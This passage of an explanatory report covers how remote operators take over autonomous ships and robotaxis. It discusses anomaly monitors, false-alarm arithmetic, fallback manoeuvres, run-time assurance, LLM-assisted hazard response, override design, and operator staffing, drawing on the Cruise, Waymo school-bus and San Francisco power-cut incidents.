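Such a comparison would flag a burning quay but not two workboats lying still in good light, because the ship has passed workboats many times. The detector can also react to things that are new but harmless. When Sinha and colleagues used embeddings of whole images in a driving simulator, the detector raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. This rose to 57% when the stored scenes came only from routes where nothing unusual appeared, because the detector then treated an unfamiliar-looking road as an anomaly. A ship moved to a new fjord might have the same problem. Descriptions in words avoided this problem in the simulator,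 but they leave out anything the object detector fails to list.

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can interpret a scene. It might infer that there is a net from a clear picture of floats strung between two workboats, so it is the most promising monitor for the fish pen. It can still miss things outside the picture, too small in it, or rare in its training data. It is also slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a robot monitor that signals an unfamiliar movement in less than a tenth of a second, and contrasts this with failures of meaning, which take longer reasoning to detect. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested a faster method, which scores how well a picture of the road matches descriptions of hazards. It worked best for hazards that change the whole scene, such as poor visibility, and the study recommends it only for conservative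 screening.

If the floats are only a few pixels wide, these monitors may all fail to raise an alarm. The ship then depends on an operator to initiate a takeover, perhaps after a radio call from one of the workboats.

Designers also need to know how late a monitor's alerts are. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) measures the delay from the start of the hazard, as determined by outside judges, to the first alert that someone can act on. If the hazard in Tempe began when the sensors first detected Herzberg, the delay was 5.4 of the 5.6 seconds available.

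### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a ship meets a situation that needs a takeover once every 5,000 hours. Its monitor detects 95% of these situations and gives one false alarm every 50 hours. In 5,000 hours, the operator can expect 0.95 genuine alerts and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is genuine (0.95/100.95, or 0.94%).

In general, if genuine events occur at rate e, the monitor detects a proportion d of them, and false alarms occur at rate f, the share of alerts that are genuine is de/(de + f). Perfect detection would raise this share only to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be genuine, the monitor could give only one false alarm in about 5,300 hours, less than a hundredth of the earlier rate.

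An operator who watches three such ships for 1,700 hours a year would get about 102 false alarms and one genuine alert. At the 97 seconds allowed in the worked budget, handling the false alarms would take only about three hours a year. The greater danger is that the operator learns to assume that nothing is wrong. People tend to answer unreliable alarms late or not at all (the cry-wolf effect), and some of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants dismissed a clear warning even without months of false ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as one way monitoring can fail.

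This problem is much harder for monitors that check a picture every second or two. Christensen and colleagues adapted Sinha and colleagues' detector for ships, and it flagged about 4% of ordinary harbour pictures. At one picture every two seconds, that is about 72 flags an hour. One false alarm in 50 hours would mean wrongly flagging only 1 in 90,000 pictures.

Designers could require four flagged pictures in a row before raising an alarm, which would delay it by six seconds. If errors were independent, this would leave one false alarm in about 217 hours. But successive pictures of the same harbour are almost identical, so errors would come in runs and the improvement would be much smaller. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but makes the monitor miss more genuine events.

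It may be better to respond to a doubtful alert with a minor precaution. The ship could slow down at the first alert and call the operator only if the cause persists. A false alarm would then delay the ship slightly, and the operator would not learn to ignore later calls.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

Slowing down is one of several things a vehicle can do while it waits.

| Fallback | Where it helps | Where it can do harm |
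|---|---|---|
| Stop | A car on a quiet street | A car in a motorway lane |
| Hold position | A ship in open water and light wind | A ship beside a burning quay |
| Continue slowly | A ship in a narrow channel that it would otherwise block | A ship heading for a hidden net |
| Return | A drone with a charged battery and a clear route | A ship whose route back leads through a storm |
| Land | A small drone over an empty field | A drone over a crowd or a burning roof |

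According to the University of York's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, handing control back to the operator is safest for some changes and unsafe for others, depending on the system's safety analysis. The guidance has a heading for practical advice on how to choose, but the text under it reads "To be determined".

Cars have the most developed classification. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) covers minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring an automated car to a stable stop when it can't continue. It divides them into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The two simplest types are both lane stops. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without steering to follow the lane, and in an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay within the lane. The car may switch types mid-manoeuvre. It should aim for the safest stop possible, not the quickest,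 and may break traffic rules to do so. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the automation cannot return to normal driving by itself.

The standard specifies parts of the manoeuvre, but not how a car should detect that it needs the manoeuvre or decide to start it. ISO explains that there are many possible triggers and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compiled nearly 30 triggers, including a group labelled "unexpected, unconsidered by design" that includes combinations of events nobody imagined. They stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available and may still be unacceptable. A car stopped in a motorway lane should usually move, but if it is faulty it might swerve into the next lane, or the remote operator might lose the connection halfway. The hard shoulder is usually less risky, though changes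 in traffic can make it unsafe later. An operator may have to choose between an unacceptable place to stay and an unacceptably risky move.

Their evidence is a set of decision trees for five of the triggers, drawn up in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. It shows what kinds of dilemma can arise but not how often they do. Still, they suggest that designers could exclude a road from the operational design domain (ODD) if the car could drive on it but would have nowhere acceptable to stop, an idea that would be useful in any sector.

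Remote control can remove a fallback that the vehicle had before. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car, and the automation's own fallback manoeuvre wasn't designed for those conditions. Braking alone may not be enough. In an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

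Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable link, so they would permit remote driving only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre. The fjord ship would need a similar system in case the link dropped while its operator was steering it past the workboats.

### Proving that the fallback stays available

A fallback is useless if it starts when the vehicle is already too close to the danger. Run-time assurance, also called a Simplex architecture, is a way to prevent this. A controller that may be too complex to verify normally steers the vehicle. A monitor switches control to a simpler controller, which engineers have verified, while the simpler one can still keep the vehicle safe.

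Let S be the set of safe states, and R the states from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle in S from then on. Before passing on a command from the complex controller, the monitor checks that every state the vehicle could reach before the next check is in R. If one isn't, the simple controller takes over at once. A vehicle that starts in R therefore either stays in R or is already under the simple controller, which can keep it in S. This holds however the complex software goes wrong, so nobody has to list its possible errors.

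For the fjord ship, the simple controller might just reverse the thrusters. Suppose this slows the ship by 0.05 metres per second every second, the thrust takes five seconds to build up, and the monitor checks once a second. The distance the ship needs at speed v is

v²/(2 × 0.05) + 6v.

This distance is just under 300 metres at 10 knots (5.14 metres per second) and about 82 metres at 5 knots. The monitor would switch controllers before an obstacle in the ship's path came closer than that.

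However, this proof also holds only if its assumptions do. A monitor that treats the water between the workboats as clear will let the complex software steer into the net, and a rope around a propeller could prevent the vessel from slowing as quickly as assumed. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to proceed and the fallback, and recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

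Engineers can at least remove programming errors from the monitor. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people, written in Lean, a language for both writing programs and checking proofs about them. The measurements and safety thresholds come from outside the verified logic, so such a proof can show that the monitor will always act when the wind exceeds 12 metres per second, but it cannot show that 12 is the right limit.

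Designers must also decide how the vehicle leaves its fallback state. The robot monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) stops the machine when it detects a violation and then rejects every further action, so the planning software cannot overrule it. A ship with such a monitor would need to exempt its operator's commands, because the fallback is meant to give the operator time to take over.

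### Giving a slow model time to think

Sinha and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their AESOP system. Its fast detector runs continuously and determines only whether a scene is unusual. When it raises an alarm, a large language model starts to work out whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared recoveries to use. A delivery drone, for example, might land in a car park or a field.

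While the drone waits for the language model's answer, it must not fly past the point where one of the recoveries becomes impossible. The controller therefore plans a path to each recovery area and makes all of the paths identical for the first K steps, where K steps is the longest the language model may take. The drone follows this common path and usually slows down as a result. If the answer arrives within K steps, every recovery that was available at the alarm is still available.

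In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the recovery area that the model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that started planning only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right area.

The guarantee also depends on K. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4, queried over the internet and reasoning step by step, took 18.9 seconds on average. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was also the most accurate of the language models tested on written descriptions of flights. It called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If a second check with these rates screened the alerts in the earlier example, false alarms would fall from 100 to 10 and about 1 alert in 13 would be genuine, but the share of genuine events missed would rise from 5%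 to 15%.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow work before an alarm. During normal flight, it looks for places to go, such as empty flat roofs, and lists broad kinds of danger, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Each of these steps takes about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, FORTRESS checks places against the list in about a hundredth of a second and plans a path in 1.3 seconds on average.

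FORTRESS assumes that dangerous scenes vary endlessly but mostly belong to a few broad kinds. This is a promising way to deal with unanticipated dangers, since a list for ships might include entanglement even if nobody had thought of drifting fish pens. In a test on written descriptions of scenes around a boat, one embedding model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and dangerous scenes) of 97%. The same model scored 73% on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. A different model scored 90% on the robot data but only 72% on the boat scenes. Designers would have to choose a model before they knew what kind of scene it would face. FORTRESS also treats each danger as a fixed zone, although some dangers, such as fish pens, can drift.

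Later systems vary in what they leave to the slow model. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, Cybo-Waiter checks conditions geometrically and uses a vision-language model only when the geometric evidence is uncertain. Code-as-Monitor turns conditions into code that can stop a robot without further calls to the model, but it misses failures that cause no visible displacement. The survey concludes that checks must need little computation and be fixed in advance to keep up with the controls. A system can wait for the slow model's judgement only if its fast part can cope with the delay.

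### Semantic Lookout

Christensen and colleagues, some of whom worked on AESOP and FORTRESS, applied this approach to ships in December 2025. Their prototype, Semantic Lookout, follows the draft MASS Code. A fast alert starts a short, cautious manoeuvre that leaves the voyage plan unchanged. The ship notifies the control centre, and the operator can override the manoeuvre at any time.

The alert system uses a vision-language model to summarize each camera image in one sentence, then compares the sentence's embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary images. In a test, it flagged all ten artificial anomalies, including a dock on fire and floating containers. With only ten anomalies, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

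After an alert, the software finds the water in a single picture from the forward camera and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that keep clear of everything else. A vision-language model chooses one of these numbered paths or tells the vessel to hold position, and gives a brief reason that the operator can read. If the model takes too long, gives an invalid answer or has no path to choose from, the vessel holds position. Because the model can choose only paths that the software has already checked, it cannot steer the vessel onto visible land, even if it misjudges the scene.

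The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but an image generator added the fires and signs. Another language model scored how well each system understood the hazard, what it implied and what to do. The best, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, scored 0.87 out of 1 and took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. At 10 knots, the fjord ship would cover about 300 metres in 59 seconds, the whole distance it needs to avoid an obstacle. In 5.7 seconds it would cover 29 metres.

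The models did worst on small, unobtrusive hazards. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water and 1% for fires. A row of floats is also small and unobtrusive, more like a diver's flag than a fire. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but no model can interpret a hazard that isn't visible in the picture.

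Understanding a scene was easier than choosing a path. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. The table compares two simple rules with the best system, which took a majority vote of three answers from GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. The last column comes from simulated movement at one knot in the ten fire scenes.

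| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Average change in distance from fire after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | 68% | 48% | +3.5 m |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | 0 m |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | −2.9 m |

The raters therefore did not accept about a third of the system's choices. Its lead over holding position is also uncertain, because with 40 scenes the 95% intervals for the best choices overlap, at 33% to 63% for the system and 24% to 53% for holding position. In the fire scenes, keeping course brought the vessel an average of 4.3 metres closer to the fire. Semantic Lookout's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away, and after ten seconds the vessel was on average slightly closer to the fire than at the start. It could not back away because all the paths led forwards.

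The team then ran the system five times on a five-metre research vessel in a harbour, with a diver's flag on a buoy. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the vessel followed it. An operator ashore then took over with a joystick and brought it to the dock. The researchers raised the alert by hand, so the runs tested the manoeuvre and the override but not the detection that must precede them.

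The override blends the two sets of commands. If m is the machine's command, h is the operator's, and α rises from 0 to 1 during the changeover, the vessel carries out

(1 − α)m + (0.5 + 0.5α)h.

Christensen and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing at least 50% human authority. At first, however, the machine's command has full weight and the operator's only half, so if the two were equal and opposite, the machine's would prevail until α passed one third. That matters little at one knot, but designers of a larger ship would have to ask whether it counts as immediate override.

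Semantic Lookout also assumes that the vessel starts from rest and makes only one choice per alert. The tests did not cover darkness, glare or hazards outside the camera's view. Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that responds in under ten seconds, repeating the assessment, and using a slower model when there is time. A ship already under way would also need something like AESOP's common path to keep its options available. None of this would help with the fish pen unless the alert went off, and it might not, because "two workboats on calm water" describes an ordinary harbour scene.

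### The Cruise collision: a fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision and began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), and she was severely injured.

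A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet when it pulled over with her underneath. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, because a car at the roadside is less likely to be hit than one in a traffic lane, but this taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving had little safety benefit. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which blamed three errors. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

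The designers had provided a suitable response, but the software could select it only if it identified the accident correctly. The same misinterpretation of the scene caused the taxi to start moving and failed to trigger a stop, which is the kind of shared fault that *Physical AI* warns about.

A cruder rule could have avoided this dependence. After any collision with a person or an unidentified object, the car would stay still until a human had checked around and underneath it. Nobody would have to foresee how a person might end up there. The rule would leave some cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps, and it would need an exception for places such as level crossings, where staying still could be deadly.

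The check would have to come before the car moved, because a remote operator would not have time to step in afterwards. Fox Business gives the taxi's speed as 7.7 miles per hour, and a car at that speed covers 20 feet in about two seconds. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track her. An operator who saw the camera image before the taxi moved might have recognised them as legs.

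## The remote operator's information, authority and workload

In another robotaxi collision, a Waymo car hit a student crossing a street in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. This time a remote agent was involved before the car moved off, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. For remote help like this to work, designers have to decide in advance what the agent can see and do, and how many vehicles share one agent.

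### What the operator sees

A ship's crew learns a lot without looking at a screen. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) observed and interviewed 44 maritime professionals, mainly on Nordic ferries and in shore centres. Engineers described noticing faults by an odd sound or smell before any alarm went off. An operator ashore has only screens, as many as 13 per workstation at one centre. Engineers on one ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, and on another ferry a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once.

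In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) proposes a separate screen for the moments after an alarm, showing only what the operator needs to understand the situation. The colour of its border shows whether the operator has to act. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and a shrinking pie chart counts down to the manoeuvre that the software will make if nobody intervenes. The screen also shows the weather, the software's analysis and alternatives that the operator can choose with a click. If another ship announces by radio that it will turn, the operator can click on its new track so that the software takes it into account.

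In the fjord, the most useful thing to show the operator would be the ship's intended track. If the screen drew the track over the camera picture, running between the two boats, the operator would have a reason to look at that stretch of water and might notice the floats. An operator learns little from a message such as "low confidence: vessel 2".

Uncertainty in the software's classifications matters to the operator mainly when it could change the plan. If the software cannot determine whether a boat is a workboat or a fishing vessel, but the ship would pass it at the same distance either way, the operator can ignore the uncertainty. If the boat might be towing something, the screen should show both possibilities and the track the ship would take in each case.

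The screen should also always show who is steering, and always in the same place. Man and Persson heard of automated systems that changed mode during critical approaches without sounding an alarm, so crews could react only afterwards.

How much else to show depends on the time left. With nine minutes, an operator can study the radar history and compare several routes. With 30 seconds, the screen should show little more than the danger, what the ship will do and when, and the controls for changing it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. It proposes adapting explanations to the operator as well, with a system that estimates the operator's workload and awareness in real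 time to decide what to explain and when. This could prevent overload, but a wrong estimate could remove information when the operator needs it.

Cutting detail carries a more basic risk because, as Porathe acknowledges, the alarm screen depends on the software interpreting the situation correctly, which it will not always do. If the software mistakes the gap between the workboats for open water, it may leave the floats off the screen. Designers can shorten the software's explanations as time runs out, but they should keep the full camera picture.

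Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes the Prometheus workstation, developed by researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). It began as a single screen in a van. After seven rounds of design and testing, it had a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and controls that give feedback by touch. The team tested it on a small autonomous ferry, milliAmpere1, and found that these features improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load. The workstation suits someone steering one vessel, but an operator watching three ships also needs to find out quickly which one is in trouble and why.

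### What the operator may do

Aurora (2026) and six other companies described in letters to US senator Edward Markey what the remote staff of their driverless cars and trucks are allowed to do. The table compares some of these powers with their equivalents for the fjord ship.

| Power | On the fjord ship | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Confirm that a boat is a workboat | Waymo's agents give cars information they ask for |
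| Approve or suggest a plan | Approve a track north of both boats | Motional's agents approve a car's plan or suggest another path |
| Set a waypoint | Move the next point of the route | Tesla's operators can change a waypoint or destination |
| Stop the vehicle | Order the ship to hold position | Motional's agents can direct a car to stop safely |
| Steer | Take the helm by joystick | Tesla's operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph |

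Operators can answer questions quickly and with little skill, but the questions cover only what the designers thought to ask. Suppose the operator has to tell the fjord ship whether the doubtful object is a workboat. The operator correctly answers yes, and the ship carries on into the net. Every question should therefore let the operator respond outside the expected answers, even if only by pressing a button that stops the ship.

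An operator who only answers questions also cannot start a takeover. According to Waymo's letter, its agents do not watch the cars. They wait in a pool, handle a request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. This uses staff efficiently, but if a car's software misinterprets a scene with full confidence, it will not request help, and no agent will be watching the car's cameras.

Porathe doubts that operators who are long out of practice could steer a ship entirely by hand, and suggests that they set its heading and speed or drag its waypoints on the chart instead. A joystick would remain for emergencies. The NTNU team is working on shared control, in which the automation steadies the vessel while the operator keeps authority over it.

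Self-driving car companies use remote steering sparingly. Tesla's operators may take control only as a last resort, and only at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

### Delay and lost connections

These speed limits make sense because a remote driver sees the road after a delay, and each command reaches the car after a further delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' figures, with typical one-way delays ranging from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds at Motional. Motional's commands took only 80 milliseconds to travel back to the car. May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds.

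With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, half a second passes between an event and the car's response, even if the remote driver reacts instantly. A car travels about 7 metres in that time at 50 kilometres an hour, and about 2 metres at 10 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Ships can tolerate somewhat longer delays, but specialists in remote pilotage told Man and Persson that more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres.

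Remote assistance is much less sensitive to network delay than remote driving. The senator's office criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. But a Waymo car waits several seconds on average for an answer, so the extra tenth of a second makes little difference. The street can change a lot during that wait, so the car has to check the advice again before acting on it. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

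A lost connection is also less of a problem with remote assistance than with remote control, because the automation is still driving. Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over, and Motional's to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. A remotely controlled vehicle loses its driver and needs the kind of dedicated fallback that Brettin and colleagues call for. Markey's office points out that even a car with remote assistance has to reach safety unaided if the connection fails, possibly in the situation that triggered its request for help. Connections do fail, and Man and Persson saw one drop while visiting a shore centre.

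A slow answer from the remote operator can be worse than a lost connection, because no equipment has failed, so nothing triggers the fallback. Requests for advice therefore need a response deadline, just as takeover requests do. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

### Override and the single point of control

In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 passengers and crew when its diesel generators began to shut down. According to Porathe, who relied on an interim investigation report and other early accounts, low oil pressure had triggered an automatic function meant to protect the engines. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted towards the rocks. It was about a ship's length from running aground when the engineers restarted the first generator.

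This kind of shutdown rule makes sense for one engine in calm water. According to Porathe, nobody had expected it to stop all the generators at once. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, because some oil remained and sheltered water was half an hour away. Deferring it could have wrecked the engines and left nothing to restart, but the crew could see the rocks and the waves, so they were better placed than the designers to weigh that risk.

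The MASS Code requires an override to be simple, independent and immediate. An operator may need it only once in several years, under stress, so it should take one action that is the same whatever the problem. It should be independent because the software it overrides may be the part that has failed. If the fjord ship's collision-avoidance program had to approve every steering order, a fault in that program could block the order meant to correct it. A remote override is less independent if it shares a data link with the normal commands.

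Once an operator has taken control, nobody else should steer. If the operator ashore orders 20 degrees of rudder to port to avoid the net while someone aboard orders 20 degrees to starboard, either turn might clear it. But a system that averaged the two orders would keep the ship on course for the net, and one that followed the latest order would swing the ship back and forth. Two people sharing control may also each assume that the other is acting.

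Man and Persson found no agreement on this question among ferry companies. Some navigators wanted the people aboard to keep control of manoeuvring, at least for now, while an engineer ashore thought the shore centre should have it from the start. Either arrangement could work, but the rules for passing control between ship and shore were largely undefined. One workable rule is that one station requests control, the other releases it, and both displays change at the same time. Designers also have to specify who may take control if the other station does not reply.

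### When a vehicle may refuse an order

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Refusal is easiest to defend when the vehicle has newer information than the operator, as when the Waymo car detected the cyclist. A vehicle can also reasonably reject orders that arrive too late or come from someone without authority, and May Mobility's system blocks both.

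A refusal based on a rule written for ordinary conditions, such as the fjord ship's hundred-metre rule, is harder to defend. A better design would give the operator the reason for the refusal and let them insist with a second, deliberate action. The vehicle could still reject an order it cannot physically carry out.

A vehicle can reject bad advice only if it can detect that it is bad. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

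The software had correctly stopped the vehicle, but the remote agent's wrong answer led it to proceed. Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurances, and asks whether the agent had an American driving licence or was working from outdated images. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, which rules out an overseas call centre as the cause, but it has not yet explained why the agent answered wrongly.

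The case shows a limit of the refusal safeguard. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor data and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. But it sent the question about the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had much less basis for rejecting the reply. Designers could let a single "yes" keep the car waiting but require a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car could pass. This would add some delay whenever the vehicle was not a school bus, and the second agent could still make the same mistake from the same picture.

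Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. A month earlier, it had told the federal road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update after similar incidents.

### How many vehicles one operator can look after

The number of vehicles one operator can handle depends on whether the operator answers questions or takes control. Porathe reports that an early European project, MUNIN, expected one operator to monitor six ships on the open ocean, fewer in busy waters and probably only one during mooring. A schedule would mix these tasks over a shift. Each ship's software would also track how ready its operator was and allow a suitable response time.

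One company in Man and Persson's study envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ferries. At another centre, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet whenever a colleague is busy with one vessel. Participants thought this arrangement might be fragile with a larger fleet. They also warned of a "carryover effect", in which an operator who switches between ships applies what is true of one ship to another. In the simulator study by Veitch and colleagues, participants performed worse with three vessels than with one.

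Suppose each of the fjord operator's three ships needs help for ten minutes once every ten hours. If the calls are independent, the chance that another ship calls while the operator is busy is about 3%. But the storm that broke up the fish farm may have left debris in front of all three ships, which would make overlapping calls more likely.

The same problem is easier to see in a large fleet. If N vehicles each ask for help at rate r, and each request takes an operator a time s, the average number of operators busy at once is N × r × s. For 1,000 vehicles that each ask once every two hours for one minute, this is

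1,000 × (1/120) × 1 ≈ 8.3.

Eight operators would fall steadily behind. With nine, about three requests in four would have to wait, and the average wait over all requests would be 68 seconds. With 12, about one in six would wait, and the average would be 3 seconds. These figures come from the Erlang C formula, which is used to staff call centres and assumes that calls arrive independently and vary randomly in length. Twelve operators for 1,000 vehicles therefore looks generous.

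Now suppose a shared event makes every vehicle ask once every five minutes. The load becomes

1,000 × (1/5) × 1 = 200 operators.

The 12 operators on duty can answer only 12 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer about once every 83 minutes. In that time, it drives for four minutes, has an operator's attention for one, and stands waiting for the other 78. At any moment, about 940 vehicles are waiting.

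If requests arrived independently at an average of eight a minute, two hundred in one minute would practically never happen. A surge that large happens because the requests share a cause. Cars in one fleet run the same software, so if the designers overlooked a situation, every car that meets it is likely to respond in the same way. Requests are therefore not independent during an unforeseen citywide event, which is when operators are needed most. Each request may also take longer to handle, because the operators have not seen the problem before either.

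As the software improves, everyday staffing figures can become a poorer guide to the staff needed for such events. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. When software handles more of the familiar situations, a company may need fewer operators on an ordinary day, but the remaining requests may be harder to answer.

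Staffing is therefore part of the safety design. Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, identified 20 hazard scenarios for a model robotaxi fleet and made the fleet's operator responsible for training, working conditions, incident procedures and keeping the vehicles connected. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has enough staff, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote workers intervene.

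### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

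Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For several hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for remote help rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting for answers at junctions where the traffic lights were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

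The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. This figure overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic and because over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows the consequences more directly. It lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, when Waymo was still trying to park its cars or bring them back.

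Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The company has not published how many requests it received during the power cut or how long each took, but it reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which allows a rough estimate of the workload. If each crossing had needed one minute of an agent's time, spread evenly over the 11 hours, about 11 agents would have been busy at any time. If half the crossings had fallen within a single hour, that hour would have required about 58 agents. The workforce also served other cities, and agents handle only the types of request they have trained for. The average workload over the day would therefore have been a poor predictor of the backlog.

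Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is a fair description of the staffing, but the cars' design also contributed. They were programmed to wait at the junction until an agent answered, so a shortage of agents led to blocked streets. If the wait had a time limit, a car could have moved out of the junction and parked until an agent was free. Some robotaxis were also blocking one another. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, agents may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

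The emergency services had trouble getting through as well. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the hotline delays, too, on the surge in requests from its cars. In the fjord, a workboat crew trying to warn the control centre about the net could face the same problem if one team handled both the ships' requests and outside calls. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

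Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company's product director told a city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would present different problems. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area at the city's fireworks show on 4 July 2026 and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026).

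Other precautions do not depend on the cause. A rise in requests of any kind could trigger an alert. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. San Francisco's agencies want companies to prepare emergency plans, expand them as their fleets grow and test them with the city.

Marking a region lets one decision replace hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake in that decision can affect every vehicle it covers. A wrong instruction to a whole fleet could send hundreds of cars through junctions where they should have stopped, whereas the wrong answer in Austin sent one car past a school bus. A second person should check such an instruction before it is sent, even during a surge.

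## Testing takeover in surprise situations and revising the specification

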